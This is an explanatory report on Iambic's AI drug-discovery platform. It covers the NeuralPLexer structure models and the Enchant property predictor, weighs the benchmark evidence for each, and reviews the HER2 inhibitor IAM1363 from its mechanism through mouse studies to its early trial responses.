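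Other researchers have altered a protein's binding pocket so that the molecule should no longer fit. A model that had learned the forces involved would move the molecule elsewhere or become less confident, but co-folding models can leave it in the memorised pose, according to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026). Hasyim himself tested Boltz-2, a freely available model, by repeatedly changing the random noise partway through a prediction. This let him reach shapes the model would otherwise almost never produce and estimate the probability it assigned to them. Boltz-2 had learned realistic protein movements, but it favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. He concluded that it had both learned physics and memorised examples.

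*Pearl* describes two examples of this weakness, one involving the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19. In each, both Pearl and Boltz-2 put the molecule in a pocket that was common in the training data instead of the correct one. Morehead and Cheng (2024) compared seven AI models, including the original NeuralPLexer, and found that on new or unusual targets a model could get the overall structure right but the contacts between protein and molecule wrong.

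Iambic's own results also show a drop, with NeuralPLexer3 placing 80.2% of molecules within 2 Å on PoseBusters but 60.7% on 572 complexes in which either the pocket or the molecule was unlike anything in the training data. Qiao and colleagues took this as evidence that the model copes with unseen targets, and it does support that, since a model that had only memorized its training data should do much worse. But the test allows familiar proteins paired with unusual molecules, which may be fairly easy cases. *MIRAGE* (2026) studied co-folding models that predict how strongly a molecule binds, and found that their accuracy depended on how familiar the protein's family was, while the molecule's resemblance to earlier ones made no significant difference.

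If structure prediction works the same way, the objection matters less for some of Iambic's drugs than for others. HER2 is a well-studied kinase, and scientists have measured the structure of its close relative EGFR hundreds of times. A model that reproduces known patterns of how drugs bind to kinases is useful to a chemist working on HER2, whether or not it captures the physics. The objection applies more strongly to Iambic's claim that its platform can find drugs for difficult targets, where the model has few known structures to draw on.

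*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* found that three co-folding models, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, predicted poses better than a docking program on 557 new structures of Mac1, a coronavirus protein. But scientists had already published many Mac1 structures, so this was a test of new molecules on a familiar protein. The OpenBind enzyme is a harder test because it is rare in public databases, and results on it varied widely between models.

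### Which models lead in 2026

An improved version of Pearl has the best results on the OpenBind data. Genesis ran it on 802 of the measured complexes in June, giving it the enzyme's empty structure but no information about where molecules bind. Pearl produced 25 poses for each complex, and Genesis counted a success if at least one was accurate and physically plausible and reproduced most of the contacts with the protein.

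| Method | What it received | Success within 2 Å | Success within 1 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Empty structure | 78% | 60% |
| Pearl | Empty structure and three amino acids at the binding site | 85% | 70% |
| GNINA | Measured bound structure | 85% | 52% |

OpenBind itself had tested six other co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. The best, Protenix, reached 27% within 1 Å, and the rest scored between 1% and 13%. Pearl's lead is therefore much larger than NeuralPLexer3's lead over AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

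Isomorphic Labs has announced the strongest result on the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses. In February 2026, it reported that its IsoDDE system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on those cases. Isomorphic and Genesis both keep their best models for their own drug programmes and partners, and no shared test shows which company's model is better.

The OpenBind comparison did not include NeuralPLexer3, whose published results are from 2024. It matched the best models then, but there is no good evidence that it still does. Free alternatives have also improved. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an update of OpenFold3 that other researchers can inspect, retrain and build on, and described it as competitive on most of the tasks it evaluated. A structure model alone therefore no longer gives Iambic much of an advantage over other drug companies. Any advantage Iambic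 has is more likely to come from Enchant, its laboratory or how well the parts work together.

Even the leading models don't always rank a correct pose first, so a chemist still has to choose among poses. When Genesis counted only the top-ranked pose instead of the best of 25, Pearl's success rate fell from 78% to 55%. *Pyrite* (2026) tested whether three public models' confidence scores could identify their best poses, and found that the scores barely beat chance. But Qiao and colleagues found that among the half of PoseBusters predictions in which NeuralPLexer3 was most confident, 96.7% were within 2 Å. Confidence scores can thus help a chemist decide which complexes to trust, even if they are a poor guide to which of several poses for one complex is right.

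The Mac1 study found a similar limit in screening, where the co-folding models were poor at distinguishing molecules that bind from ones that just look as if they should. Only a laboratory test can confirm whether a molecule binds, so there is good reason to make and test molecules every week.

New measurements can also improve the models. None of the untuned models OpenBind tested came within 2 Å of the measured structure in more than 55% of cases, even with 25 attempts, but a version of OpenFold3 with extra training on the enzyme reached 76%. Iambic could improve its models the same way with its own data on HER2 or any other target. But this training needs measured structures, which usually take longer to produce than the binding tests that fit in a weekly cycle.

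## How does the Enchant model predict a molecule's behaviour in the body?

A molecule can bind tightly to its target and still be useless as a drug. It may never get from the gut into the blood, the liver may destroy it within minutes, or it may poison the heart. Structure models such as NeuralPLexer don't address these problems. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and Iambic board member, made this point when Iambic released Enchant, according to Xie, who writes for the pharmaceutical trade-fair organiser CPHI.

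Half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of the drug in the blood, is one of the properties chemists most want to know early. After a day, a quarter of a drug with a 12-hour half-life remains, compared with less than a thousandth if the half-life is 2 hours. One pill a day may be enough for the 12-hour drug.

In a week, a laboratory can measure how fast liver enzymes break down hundreds of different molecules. Measuring a molecule's half-life in people requires a clinical trial, which few molecules reach. The public half-life dataset listed in *SMILES-Mamba* (2024) has only 667 molecules. Predictions from simple models trained on it had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 with the measured half-lives, where 1 means the predicted and measured rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Iambic's *Enchant whitepaper* (2024) calls the gap between plentiful laboratory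 data and scarce human data a "data wall".

### How Iambic trains Enchant

Enchant is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Transformers process sequences of tokens, which in a chatbot are words or pieces of words. In Enchant, tokens can also represent parts of a molecule, amino acids in a protein or laboratory test results, according to *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers for Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, Iambic's paper on the second version of Enchant.

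A training example might consist of a molecule's atoms and bonds, the name of a liver test and the result. Transformers usually learn by predicting tokens hidden from them. If the result is hidden, the network has to predict it from the molecule and the name of the test. Because one network handles every test, it can use what it learns from one to predict the results of another. For instance, greasy molecules tend to stick to proteins in the blood and dissolve poorly in water, so data on either property help predict the other.

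After this first stage, called pretraining, Iambic adapts the model to particular properties through a "parameter-efficient" form of fine-tuning. Such methods usually leave most of the network's parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. A network free to change billions of parameters could simply memorise 25 examples. Iambic repeats the fine-tuning every week with new results from its own laboratory.

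### Why a cheap liver test helps to predict half-life in people

Half-life depends on two other quantities:

half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood the body clears of a drug each hour. The volume of distribution reflects how much of the drug has moved out of the blood into other tissues. A drug with a volume of distribution of 70 litres and a clearance of 7 litres an hour has a half-life of 6.9 hours.

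Suppose liver enzymes attack this drug at one particular hydrogen atom, and a chemist wants to know what would happen if she replaced it with fluorine. A model trained only on the human half-lives of 25 drugs may have no examples of such a swap. But liver tests on tens of thousands of molecules will include many pairs that differ in just this way, from which a model can learn, for example, that the swap typically halves the rate of breakdown. If the liver alone removes the drug, clearance then falls to 3.5 litres an hour and the half-life doubles to 13.9 hours.

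The model then only has to learn from the human data how a rate in a test tube translates into a rate in a person. This relationship is much simpler than the one between chemical structure and half-life. On a logarithmic scale it might be close to a straight line, and 25 molecules are enough to estimate a line's slope and height.

The liver is rarely the only organ that clears a drug. If the kidneys account for 2 of the 7 litres an hour, halving the liver's share leaves a clearance of 4.5 litres an hour and a half-life of 10.8 hours. Animal studies provide information about the kidneys that liver tests can't. That may be why Enchant's predictions of human half-life improved when Iambic added data from mice and then from larger animals.

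The idea predates Enchant. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2018) used it in *An Integrated Transfer Learning and Multitask Learning Approach for Pharmacokinetic Parameter Prediction* to predict half-life and three other properties in humans. *Physical formula enhanced multi-task learning for pharmacokinetics prediction* (2024) found that pretraining on noisy data helped, provided the pretraining task resembled the final one. Iambic mainly added scale and a wider range of data.

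### Three versions in two years

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | October 2024 | May 2025 | September 2026 |
| Parameters | 1 billion | more than ten times version 1 | 41 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.25 trillion | – | 4.5 trillion |
| Kinds of data | 15 | – | 16 |
| Compared with | XGBoost, Chemprop, earlier half-life models | Version 1, TxGemma, a laboratory test | – |

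The figures for version 1 come from an Iambic workshop paper, *Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformer for Small Molecule Drug Discovery* (Sirumalla, Farina and colleagues, 2024). The paper doesn't use the name Enchant but almost certainly describes the same model. It reports that the model beat XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and Chemprop, a neural network that treats a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds.

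Iambic emphasised human half-life in the public release. Enchant, trained on all the available data, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.74, against 0.58 for the best earlier model. If half-lives follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, a score of 0.74 means correctly picking the longer-lasting of two random drugs about 77% of the time, compared with about 70% for a score of 0.58. The test set probably had around 150 molecules, which would put the margin of error on 0.74 at about 0.65 to 0.81, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

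Iambic also trained versions of the model with human data on only five molecules, and reported that they still predicted half-life well. In the press release, Iambic (2024) said that Enchant would let the company eliminate years of preclinical research. A correlation of 0.74 can't support that claim, because it measures only whether the model puts drugs in the right order. A model could order them perfectly even if every half-life it predicted were ten times too long.

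Iambic's *Enchant v2* (2025) compared version 2 of the model with version 1 and TxGemma, a 9-billion-parameter drug-discovery model from Google DeepMind. On Kinase200, a benchmark for predicting how strongly molecules act on different kinases, the median Pearson correlation was 0.69 for version 2, 0.61 for version 1 and 0.55 for TxGemma. Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and measurements follow a straight line, and its square gives the share of the variation that each model accounts for, which is 48%, 37% and 30%. Version 2 also had the best results on every property in a dataset from the drug company Biogen that covers breakdown by the liver, binding to blood proteins and solubility.

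In another test, Version 2 predicted a measure of how molecules affect breast cancer cells. Its pretraining data included results for only 12 molecules, and it was not fine-tuned on this property. Its predictions for other molecules still had a correlation of 0.45 with the measurements, accounting for about 20% of the variation. That is too weak to choose a drug by, but it could help a chemist decide which molecules to make first.

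Iambic reported no such progress in predicting half-life. A model trained on the full human dataset scored 0.74, the same as six months earlier. Either the tenfold larger model did no better on this test or Iambic repeated the old result. The new finding was that Enchant, given human half-lives for only about 25 molecules, beat earlier models trained on the full dataset.

### Did Enchant beat a laboratory test?

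Iambic claims that version 2 of Enchant predicts clearance in living rats better than the industry's standard laboratory test, in which chemists make the molecule and expose it to liver cells. Enchant scored 0.70 and the laboratory test 0.35 on AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random high-clearance compound above a random low-clearance one. Guessing would score 0.5.

The laboratory test's score of 0.35 is worse than guessing, and reversing its ranking would have scored 0.65, nearly as much as Enchant. Iambic chose this drug programme because it had noticed a mismatch between clearance in the laboratory and in animals, so the laboratory test was bound to do badly. Enchant had also been trained on some of the programme's rat data, so it could detect the mismatch. That is useful because chemists do run into such programmes, but it is not evidence that Enchant can replace liver-cell tests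 in general.

Iambic's paper on version 2 gives different figures for what seems to be the same comparison, 0.74 for Enchant and 0.51 for the laboratory test. The laboratory test is no better than chance here, but Enchant's lead is smaller. Iambic may have added compounds or changed the calculation.

### What was the "architectural leap"?

Iambic described version 3 of Enchant as an "architectural leap" over version 2, pharmaphorum reported. In machine learning, architecture means how a network's layers are arranged and connected. The figures Iambic released with the model cover its size and training data, not its architecture. Robinson (2026), in *AbbVie and Iambic*, listed 41 billion parameters, 4.5 trillion tokens and 16 kinds of data, including text, protein structures, images, clinical trials and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug).

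If version 2 had more than 10 billion parameters, version 3 is at most about four times as large, a smaller increase than the previous one. The training data have doubled since version 1 and include one more kind of data. These changes alone would make version 3 a larger model of the same type, so the phrase must refer to some other change or be marketing. One possibility is a "hybrid" model, which combines what a network learns from data with structure that scientists build in. Iambic has advertised a job investigating such models, but whether version 3 is one is unknown.

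The clearest change from version 2 to version 3 is the number of properties. Iambic (2025) wrote that version 2 predicted "dozens", while Iambic trained version 3 on more than 6,000. That total depends on how Iambic counts properties. People have about 500 kinases, so if inhibition of each one is a separate property, kinases alone account for hundreds. Training on a property also doesn't guarantee good predictions of it, particularly if the data include few measurements of it.

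Neither Robinson nor pharmaphorum gave test scores for version 3. AbbVie, which will use the model in its own research, called its accuracy "industry-leading" in the partnership announcement. AbbVie may well have tested the model before signing, but a new partner's statement without figures is weak evidence.

Robinson also mentioned "predictable scaling laws", meaning that accuracy rises steadily with model size. Iambic had shown this trend for version 2, using a score averaged over many tasks. Such an average can rise even when predictions of some properties do not improve, which may have been the case for half-life.

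### How hard were the tests?

All of these scores come from Iambic, which chose the tests and ran the rival models. It took some care to be fair, giving every model in the version 2 comparisons the same training and test molecules and fine-tuning TxGemma with Google DeepMind's own published code.

A comparison on identical data is fair, but it can still be easy if the test molecules closely resemble the training molecules. Guo and Ding (2026), in *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, separated the two sets in three ways. The easiest is a random split. Drugs come in families, such as the statins, so a random split will often put one statin in the training set and a near-copy in the test set. A scaffold split keeps all molecules with the same core in the same set. The hardest split groups molecules by overall similarity and holds out whole groups for testing, which is closest to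 what a chemist faces with a new type of molecule.

Iambic randomly chose the 25 molecules whose human data it used to train the model. It did not explain how it chose the test molecules, so the 0.74 result may partly reflect chemical similarity between the test and training molecules.

Enchant's pretraining data may also include the half-lives it is asked to predict. The data include text, and scientists have published the half-lives of many drugs in papers and textbooks. Iambic doesn't explain in its white paper whether it removed such passages. If some remained, a model described as "trained on five molecules" may have been trained on information about many more.

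### How rival models do in 2026

The best protection against both problems is a blind test, in which the organisers keep the answers secret until everyone has submitted predictions. OpenADMET, a project that produces open data on how the body handles drugs, ran one in 2025 and 2026 using measurements from Expansion Therapeutics. About 370 groups took part, and the data covered more than 7,000 compounds, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026). Inductive Bio, a start-up in New York, came first. Some teams competed under pseudonyms, so it is unclear whether Iambic entered.

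Inductive Bio trained separate models for small groups of related properties, while Enchant learns everything in one network. Merck, which also ranked near the top, trained on many properties at once. It is still unclear which approach is better.

The results support the idea behind Enchant. When Inductive Bio retrained its models without any outside data, accuracy fell on every property. Another leading team, deepmirror, found that about 50 compounds from a drug programme, combined with outside data, were enough for a useful model of solubility.

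Accurate predictions depend heavily on clean data. Inductive Bio noticed that many early compounds had suspiciously similar solubilities, probably because the laboratory had tested them only up to a lower maximum concentration. Correcting these values improved the company's predictions. Enchant draws on data from dozens of sources, so finding such faults in all of them is much harder.

Other 2026 research is less encouraging for large models. Guo and Ding ran 156 comparisons on 26 properties, and simple methods such as decision trees won 47.4% of them, against 28.8% for models pretrained on molecules written as text. Wijaya and Babaei, in *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, tested three pretrained models with 10 to 1,000 training examples. With fewer than 100 examples, none did meaningfully better than guessing the average every time.

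That seems to contradict Iambic's results with 5 and 25 molecules, but Enchant was pretrained on different data. Wijaya and Babaei studied the common approach of pretraining on the structures of millions of molecules, without any measurements. Such a model learns which structures are common, but nothing about how fast the liver breaks them down. Enchant's pretraining includes measurements, which accounted for most of the benefit in the half-life example. The largest pretrained model in Guo and Ding's study was also much smaller than Enchant, with 77 million parameters. Neither study tested Enchant, so they don't refute Iambic's claims, but they are reasons to want an independent test.

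Competitors are also moving on to harder predictions. Days before Enchant version 3 came out, Inductive Bio's *Inductive Launches Beacon-2, Making Human Dose Computable for Chemists and AI Agents* (2026) announced a system that predicts the effective human dose from a molecule's structure. In an earlier trial on about 325 compounds, the company estimated blood levels from laboratory measurements and again from its models' predictions, and the two estimates typically differed by a factor of 2.7. Neither estimate involved blood from a person or an animal, and Inductive Bio described the result as support for the approach, not validation.

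### Is this "molecular superintelligence"?

In September 2026, Iambic's chief executive, Tom Miller, called the combination of Enchant and NeuralPLexer a "molecular superintelligence platform". Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The word "molecular" limits the claim to chemistry, but supporting it would still require evidence that Iambic's models far outperform expert chemists.

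Iambic has compared Enchant with other models and with one laboratory test, but its reports on the first two versions include no comparison with chemists. Enchant might easily outperform chemists at estimating half-life from a drawing of a molecule, because people are poor at it. That would be weak evidence of superintelligence, since much older software, which nobody called superintelligent, might outperform them too. Wu highlighted a more modest claim in Iambic's regulatory filings, that its approach could disrupt drug discovery.

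The published scores cover how the body handles a molecule and how strongly the molecule acts on certain proteins and cells. Iambic says Enchant predicts "clinical" properties. Half-life in people is one, but the results that matter most in cancer trials are whether tumours shrink and whether patients live longer. Iambic has published no evidence that Enchant can predict these results, on which most drugs fail in phase 2.

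Trial results for IAM1363, Iambic's most advanced drug, would provide little evidence of how well Enchant works. Iambic had already chosen the drug and was preparing it for human trials when it finished training the first version of Enchant in early 2024, so good results would mainly be evidence of the quality of its chemists and earlier software. The next two drugs, IAM217 and IAM-C1, could provide a better test. If Iambic published Enchant's predictions of their half-lives and safe doses before the first patients received the drugs, anyone could check the predictions against the trial results.

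## What is IAM1363, and what have its trials shown?

IAM1363 is a once-a-day capsule that blocks HER2. Iambic designed it to avoid blocking EGFR and to reach tumours in the brain, which the older HER2 pills do poorly. In the first patient results, released in October 2025, Iambic (2025) reported that tumours had shrunk enough to count as a response in 5 of 18 people on the higher doses.

### How HER2 drives a cancer

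HER2 sits in the cell's outer membrane, with one end outside the cell and a kinase inside. It belongs to a family of four receptors, along with EGFR, HER3 and HER4. When two of them pair up, a kinase adds phosphate to their inner tails, and other proteins bind the phosphate and relay a signal to grow and divide. EGFR usually has to bind a growth factor, a signalling molecule from outside the cell, before it can pair. No growth factor is known to bind HER2, which is always ready to pair, so the signal depends heavily on how much HER2 the cell makes.

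A normal breast cell carries roughly 20,000 HER2 molecules. In 15% to 20% of breast cancers, the cells have extra copies of the HER2 gene and can carry up to two million HER2 molecules. Doctors call these tumours HER2-positive. In 2% to 4% of non-small cell lung cancers, the most common kind of lung cancer, a mutation in the gene keeps the kinase active even if the cell makes a normal amount of it. Many of these mutations insert a few amino acids into the region of the kinase encoded by exon 20, a part of the gene. The insertion also changes the shape of the pocket that a drug has to enter. According to ILCN, a news site for lung cancer specialists, these changes in shape and the side effects of blocking EGFR long made it hard to develop pills for HER2-mutant lung cancer.

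Antibodies such as trastuzumab attach to the outer end of HER2. Pills enter the cell and occupy the pocket where the kinase holds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. The review *Targeted Therapies for Each Subtype of Breast Cancer* explains that a pill can therefore still work when changes to the inner part of HER2 make a tumour resistant to trastuzumab.

### Why the older pills cause rash and diarrhoea

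The kinase domains of HER2 and EGFR share about four fifths of their amino acids, and their ATP pockets are even more similar. Lapatinib, the first HER2 pill, blocks both proteins about equally. The skin and gut lining need EGFR to renew themselves, so blocking it causes rashes and diarrhoea.

Blocking both could help. HER2 often pairs with its relatives, and a drug that blocks several of them may stop more of the signal but also be more toxic, according to *Molecular Targeting of the Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor-2 (HER2) Genes*.

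The side effects limit the dose, and a low dose does little against HER2. Cells whose HER2 is only partly blocked can move more HER3 to the surface, which restores the signal. Iambic attributes the limited success of earlier pills to a compensatory mechanism, probably this one, that requires a larger gap between the effective and toxic doses.

Some arithmetic shows how large the gap has to be. Pharmacologists measure a drug's strength by its IC50, the concentration that blocks half of the target. For a drug that binds and lets go again,

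share blocked = concentration / (concentration + IC50)

Blocking 90% of HER2 takes a drug concentration of 9 times the IC50, and blocking 99% takes 99 times the IC50, which is eleven times as much drug. How much EGFR the drug blocks at that higher concentration depends on its selectivity, which is its IC50 for EGFR divided by its IC50 for HER2.

| Selectivity for HER2 over EGFR | HER2 blocked | EGFR blocked |
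|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 99% | 99% |
| 500-fold | 99% | 17% |
| 1,000-fold | 99% | 9% |
| 5,000-fold | 99% | 2% |

Lapatinib is close to the first row. Tucatinib, a HER2 pill approved in 2020, is close to the second in laboratory tests.

Iambic reported IAM1363's selectivity as over 1,000-fold in a June 2025 release, reprinted in 1stOncology's *Iambic Completes Dose Escalation in Ongoing Phase 1/1B Study* (2025), and as over 5,000-fold four months later. These figures can both be true, since "over 1,000" includes 5,000 and different tests often give different ratios. Based on the table, the difference seems small in practice, because going from no preference to 500-fold removes most of the effect on EGFR and each further step removes less. However, the formula is only a rough guide for IAM1363, because the drug binds HER2 irreversibly and so its effect builds up over time.

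pharmaphorum described IAM1363's weak effect on EGFR as unlike that of other drugs in its class. That was true of the older ones. But tucatinib's designers also set out to avoid EGFR, as *Preclinical and clinical activity of DZD1516* notes, and so did the makers of zongertinib, a lung cancer pill approved in 2025.

Tucatinib's record also suggests that sparing EGFR won't eliminate diarrhoea. In its main trial, HER2CLIMB, 81% of patients on tucatinib had diarrhoea, compared with 53% on placebo, with both groups taking the same two other cancer drugs. Most cases were mild, but the difference is large for a drug that barely inhibits EGFR. Blocking HER2 itself may cause some of the diarrhoea, and greater selectivity can't prevent that.

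### Why the brain matters

The cells that line the brain's blood vessels fit tightly together and pump many foreign molecules back into the blood. An antibody is about 300 times as heavy as a typical pill molecule, and very little crosses this blood–brain barrier. The antibody trastuzumab can therefore control a cancer in the rest of the body while cancer cells that have reached the brain keep growing.

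*Intracranial Metastatic Disease* reports a comparison of patients with HER2-positive breast cancer in which tumours spread to the brain in 37.8% of those who received trastuzumab with chemotherapy and 25.0% of those who received chemotherapy alone. The rate was probably higher with trastuzumab because patients on it lived longer, which gave the cancer more time to reach the brain. After brain tumours appeared, median survival was 14.9 months in the trastuzumab group and 4.0 months in the other group.

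A pill may not reach the brain either. *Distribution analysis of epertinib in brain metastasis of HER2-positive breast cancer* reports that mice given lapatinib had very little of it in their breast cancer tumours in the brain, probably because of the pumps in the blood-brain barrier. Tucatinib does better. In the HER2CLIMB trial, growing or untreated brain tumours shrank in 26 of 55 patients on tucatinib and in 4 of 20 on placebo.

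When Iambic announced a collaboration with the drug company Jazz Pharmaceuticals, it said that IAM1363 enters the brain about ten times as well as the approved HER2 pills. If that holds in people, the drug could help patients whose brain tumours tucatinib doesn't control. But the ratio doesn't show whether enough IAM1363 reaches the brain to block HER2 there, because that also depends on the dose and on how strongly the drug binds.

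Trastuzumab deruxtecan (T-DXd, sold as Enhertu), which is trastuzumab with a chemotherapy drug attached, has turned out to work in the brain despite its size. In the trial DESTINY-Breast12, it shrank brain tumours in about 72% of patients who had measurable ones, perhaps because the blood-brain barrier leaks around tumours. OncLive's *T-DXd Plus Pertuzumab Improves Outcomes in HER2+ Breast Cancer With Brain Metastases* (2026) reports that T-DXd combined with pertuzumab, another HER2 antibody, also did better than the older standard treatment in patients who already had brain tumours, both in the brain and elsewhere. That was an exploratory analysis of part of a larger trial, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's main result. Even so, entering the brain gives a new pill less of an advantage than it would have ten years ago.

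### What "type II" means

Three amino acids form part of the switch between a kinase's active and inactive shapes. They are called DFG, after the one-letter codes for aspartate (D), phenylalanine (F) and glycine (G). In HER2 they are at positions 863 to 865 of the chain, according to *Quinazolin-4(3H)-one based potential multiple tyrosine kinase inhibitors with excellent cytotoxicity*. When the kinase is active, the aspartate points into the ATP pocket and helps hold the ATP in place. In one inactive shape, called DFG-out, the aspartate and phenylalanine trade places, and the phenylalanine's move opens a second pocket behind the first.

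A type I inhibitor fills a kinase's ATP pocket when the kinase is in its active shape. A type II inhibitor fills that pocket and extends into the one behind it, holding the kinase in its inactive shape. The best-known type II inhibitor is imatinib (Gleevec), which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia into a disease that most patients live with for decades.

IAM1363 is the first reported type II inhibitor of HER2, according to BioWorld's *Iambic's IAM-1363 shows promise in HER2+ cancers* (2026). BioWorld credits the drug's discovery to a combination of AI and high-throughput experimentation, in which machines run many small experiments side by side. A chemist starting from HER2's usual structure would not have seen a second pocket to target. Iambic built NeuralPLexer to predict such changes of shape, but it is unclear whether the model or a laboratory experiment revealed the pocket.

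The second pocket could explain the drug's selectivity, since related kinases can differ there and in how easily they flip. The irreversible bond is a less likely explanation, because irreversible HER2 drugs usually attach to a cysteine, a reactive amino acid, at the edge of the ATP pocket, and EGFR has a cysteine in the same place.

In cell tests, a few nanomoles per litre of IAM1363 were enough to halve the activity of normal HER2, several mutants and a shortened form called p95HER2. The mutants include the exon 20 insertions found in lung cancer. p95HER2 lacks most of the part of HER2 that sits outside the cell, so trastuzumab cannot bind to it, but its kinase still works.

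### What the drug did in mice

Iambic's scientists implanted human tumours in mice and compared IAM1363 with existing drugs. In mice whose tumours had p95HER2, IAM1363 shrank the tumours at a dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and some disappeared. At best, the highest dose of tucatinib that the mice could tolerate stopped the tumours growing, and T-DXd had only a marginal effect.

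The choice of tumour favoured IAM1363 over T-DXd, which must attach to the outer end of HER2 before the cell takes up its chemotherapy. The comparison with tucatinib is fairer because both drugs work inside the cell.

Other experiments addressed the concern that a cancer could use EGFR to resist a drug that spares it. IAM1363 shrank a breast tumour and an ovarian tumour that had high levels of both HER2 and EGFR. It also shrank an oesophageal tumour with extra HER2 and a mutation in KRAS, a protein further along the same signalling chain.

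A fourth result is harder to interpret. IAM1363 shrank tumours grown from HCC827, a line of human lung cancer cells with moderate HER2 and high EGFR. These cells carry a mutated EGFR that drives their growth, so a drug that acted only on HER2 shouldn't have done much. IAM1363 may also block the mutated EGFR while sparing the normal form. If so, blocking HER2 doesn't account for all of the drug's effects in animals. That wouldn't necessarily be a drawback, since the rash and diarrhoea come from blocking normal EGFR.

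In September 2025, Iambic presented further results in lung cancer. The drug shrank tumours with an exon 20 mutation and helped mice with cancer in the brain live longer. It also collected more in tumours than elsewhere in the body. That may be because IAM1363 stays attached to HER2 after binding, so tissue with more HER2 retains more of the drug.

A drug normally needs results like these before a trial can start, and most cancer drugs that fail in patients first shrank tumours in mice.

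### How the trial works

The first patient received IAM1363 in March 2024. The phase 1/1b trial has no comparison group and is open-label, meaning doctors and patients know what the patient is taking. It has four parts, according to the National Cancer Institute's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*.

By June 2025, Iambic had finished raising the dose in the first part of the trial and had taken two doses into the second part to compare them in more patients. Cancer researchers used to choose the highest dose patients could tolerate. But a lower dose of a drug that blocks one protein may work just as well and cause fewer side effects, so the FDA now encourages companies to compare doses before they start a large trial.

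The third part will enrol separate groups for particular cancers in two stages, which limits how many people receive the drug if it doesn't work. If a 10% response rate would be too low to pursue and 30% would be promising, a standard plan is to treat 15 patients and stop if no more than one responds. Otherwise ten more join, and the drug passes if at least 6 of the 25 respond. Iambic may use different numbers. The fourth part combines IAM1363 with other drugs.

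The trial accepts adults with HER2-altered cancer who couldn't tolerate their last treatment or whose cancer grew during it. People with brain tumours can join unless they need surgery or radiation immediately. Patients must have good heart function, because heart muscle also relies on HER2. The trial excludes most people who have had lung inflammation. About 243 patients are due to take part, according to the British Health Research Authority's register entry, *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in Participants with Advanced Cancers*.

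### Five responses in 18 patients

Iambic presented the first results at the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress in Berlin. They cover patients who took at least 960 milligrams a day.

| Tumours measured | Patients | Partial responses | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the brain | 18 | 5 | 28% | 10% to 54% |
| In the brain | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1% to 91% |

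Iambic announced only the percentages and the group sizes, so the response counts and confidence intervals are calculated from those. A partial response means that the combined diameter of the measured tumours fell by at least 30%. For a round tumour, a 30% drop in diameter is a loss of about two thirds of its volume.

These results are good evidence that the drug has an effect, because advanced solid tumours rarely shrink that much without treatment and the patients had already received many other drugs. Some responders had previously received T-DXd or tucatinib, so IAM1363 can work in at least some people after other HER2 drugs.

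The five responses among 18 patients give only a rough estimate of how often IAM1363 works. If the true response rate were 10%, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing five or more responses. If it were 50%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing five or fewer. The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 50%, and the drug's prospects would be very different at the two ends of that range. One response among three patients with brain tumours shows little more than that a response there is possible.

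The 18 patients also had different diseases. Iambic reported activity in six groups: HER2-mutant lung and kidney cancers, HER2-positive breast and stomach cancers, and lung and ovarian cancers with extra copies of the HER2 gene. There were only five or six responses in total, so no single cancer can have had more than a few. "Activity" may also include tumours that shrank by less than 30%. Iambic gave no response rate for any one cancer, and a rate based on so few patients would have meant little.

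Leaving out the lower doses is reasonable if they were too weak to work, but it raises the response rate, and choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can raise it further by chance. The announcement also doesn't specify whether a second scan confirmed the responses. Trials usually require this confirmation because some responses disappear by the next scan.

The biggest gap is that the announcement gives no rates for any side effect, although Iambic's chief medical officer, Neil Josephson, said the company was encouraged by the drug's safety. Iambic designed IAM1363 to cause less rash and diarrhoea than earlier drugs, and 18 patients would be enough to notice if most of them had severe diarrhoea. The trial also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients live longer than they would have on another drug.

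Miller called the data compelling and said that they reinforced the drug's potential to be the best in its class. The data support the first claim better than the second, because they include no comparison of IAM1363 with another HER2 drug.

### How it compares with existing drugs

IAM1363's four most relevant rivals include tucatinib and T-DXd. The FDA approved tucatinib in 2020 for HER2-positive breast cancer, combined with trastuzumab and the chemotherapy drug capecitabine, and in 2023 for some bowel cancers. T-DXd has been on the US market for breast cancer since 2019. It was later approved for stomach cancer, HER2-mutant lung cancer and any solid tumour with very high HER2. Since December 2025, doctors have also been able to give it with pertuzumab as the first treatment for advanced HER2-positive breast cancer.

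The other two are pills for HER2-mutant lung cancer. Boehringer Ingelheim's zongertinib received accelerated approval in August 2025 for previously treated patients (Caffrey, 2025). MD Anderson's *Oral drug demonstrates promising anti-tumor activity in patients with advanced lung cancer* (2025) described trial results for Bayer's sevabertinib while the drug was under priority review. The FDA approved it a month later, also for previously treated patients.

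| Drug | Patients | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| IAM1363 | Several cancers, after other treatments | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Tucatinib, with trastuzumab and capecitabine | Breast cancer, after other treatments | 138 of 340 (41%) |
| T-DXd | Breast cancer, after a median of six treatments | 112 of 184 (61%) |
| T-DXd | Breast cancer, mostly after one or two treatments | 208 of 261 (80%) |
| T-DXd | HER2-mutant lung cancer, after other treatments | 50 of 102 (49%) |
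| Zongertinib | HER2-mutant lung cancer, no earlier treatment | 57 of 74 (77%) |
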